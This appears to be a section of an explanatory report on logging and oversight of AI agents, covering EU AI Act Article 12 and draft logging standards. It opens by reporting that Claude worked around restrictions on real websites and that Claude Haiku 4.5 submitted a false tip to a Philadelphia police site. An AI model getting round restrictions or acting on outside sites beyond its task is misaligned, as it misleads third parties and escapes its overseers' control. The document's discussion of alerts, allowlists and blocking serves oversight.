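### Who reads the log, and how soon

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

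*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (The Business Times, 2026) report that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

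A signed log would not have shortened this delay by itself. Signatures and hashes help once someone has a reason to examine a record, but they don't alert anyone to an unusual action. The police had their own copy of the tip, but a recipient's copy is useful only if someone compares it with the sender's log.

Random reviews would probably miss an incident like this. If staff read 5% of an agent's runs, they have a 95% chance of missing the one that contains a false tip. A program can check every run for actions that should be rare, such as submitting a form to a website outside the test, and could alert a person within seconds. Checking for such submissions requires a list of permitted sites, and a harness with that list could block them before they happened.

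Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents further false tips from those tests without depending on anyone to read a log. Operators can't do the same for agents that need the internet to work, so they have to decide which actions require an immediate alert, who receives it and how quickly that person must respond.

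### What the law and the standards require

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. Other articles require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

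These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among their uses. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028.

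Whether Article 12 covers an agent depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that tidies an inbox normally would not.

Article 12 does not mention hash chains or signed receipts. Zhao and colleagues note that it also does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute or who should keep them. A company could therefore log the required events and still be unable to prove to an outsider that an agent carried out a command.

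The planned international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements for recording events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. Companies are meant to use it together with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached its final draft stage in spring 2026. It was still at that stage in September. The standard has no compliance date of its own, because companies follow such standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

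A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act and refers to the international standard. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft that covers how to choose which events to log and what to tell the companies that use a system. The draft was still awaiting approval in late September.

*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) matches the fields of signed receipts to Articles 12 and 26 of the Act. It is another individual Internet-Draft, so a company that follows it can't assume regulators will accept the result.
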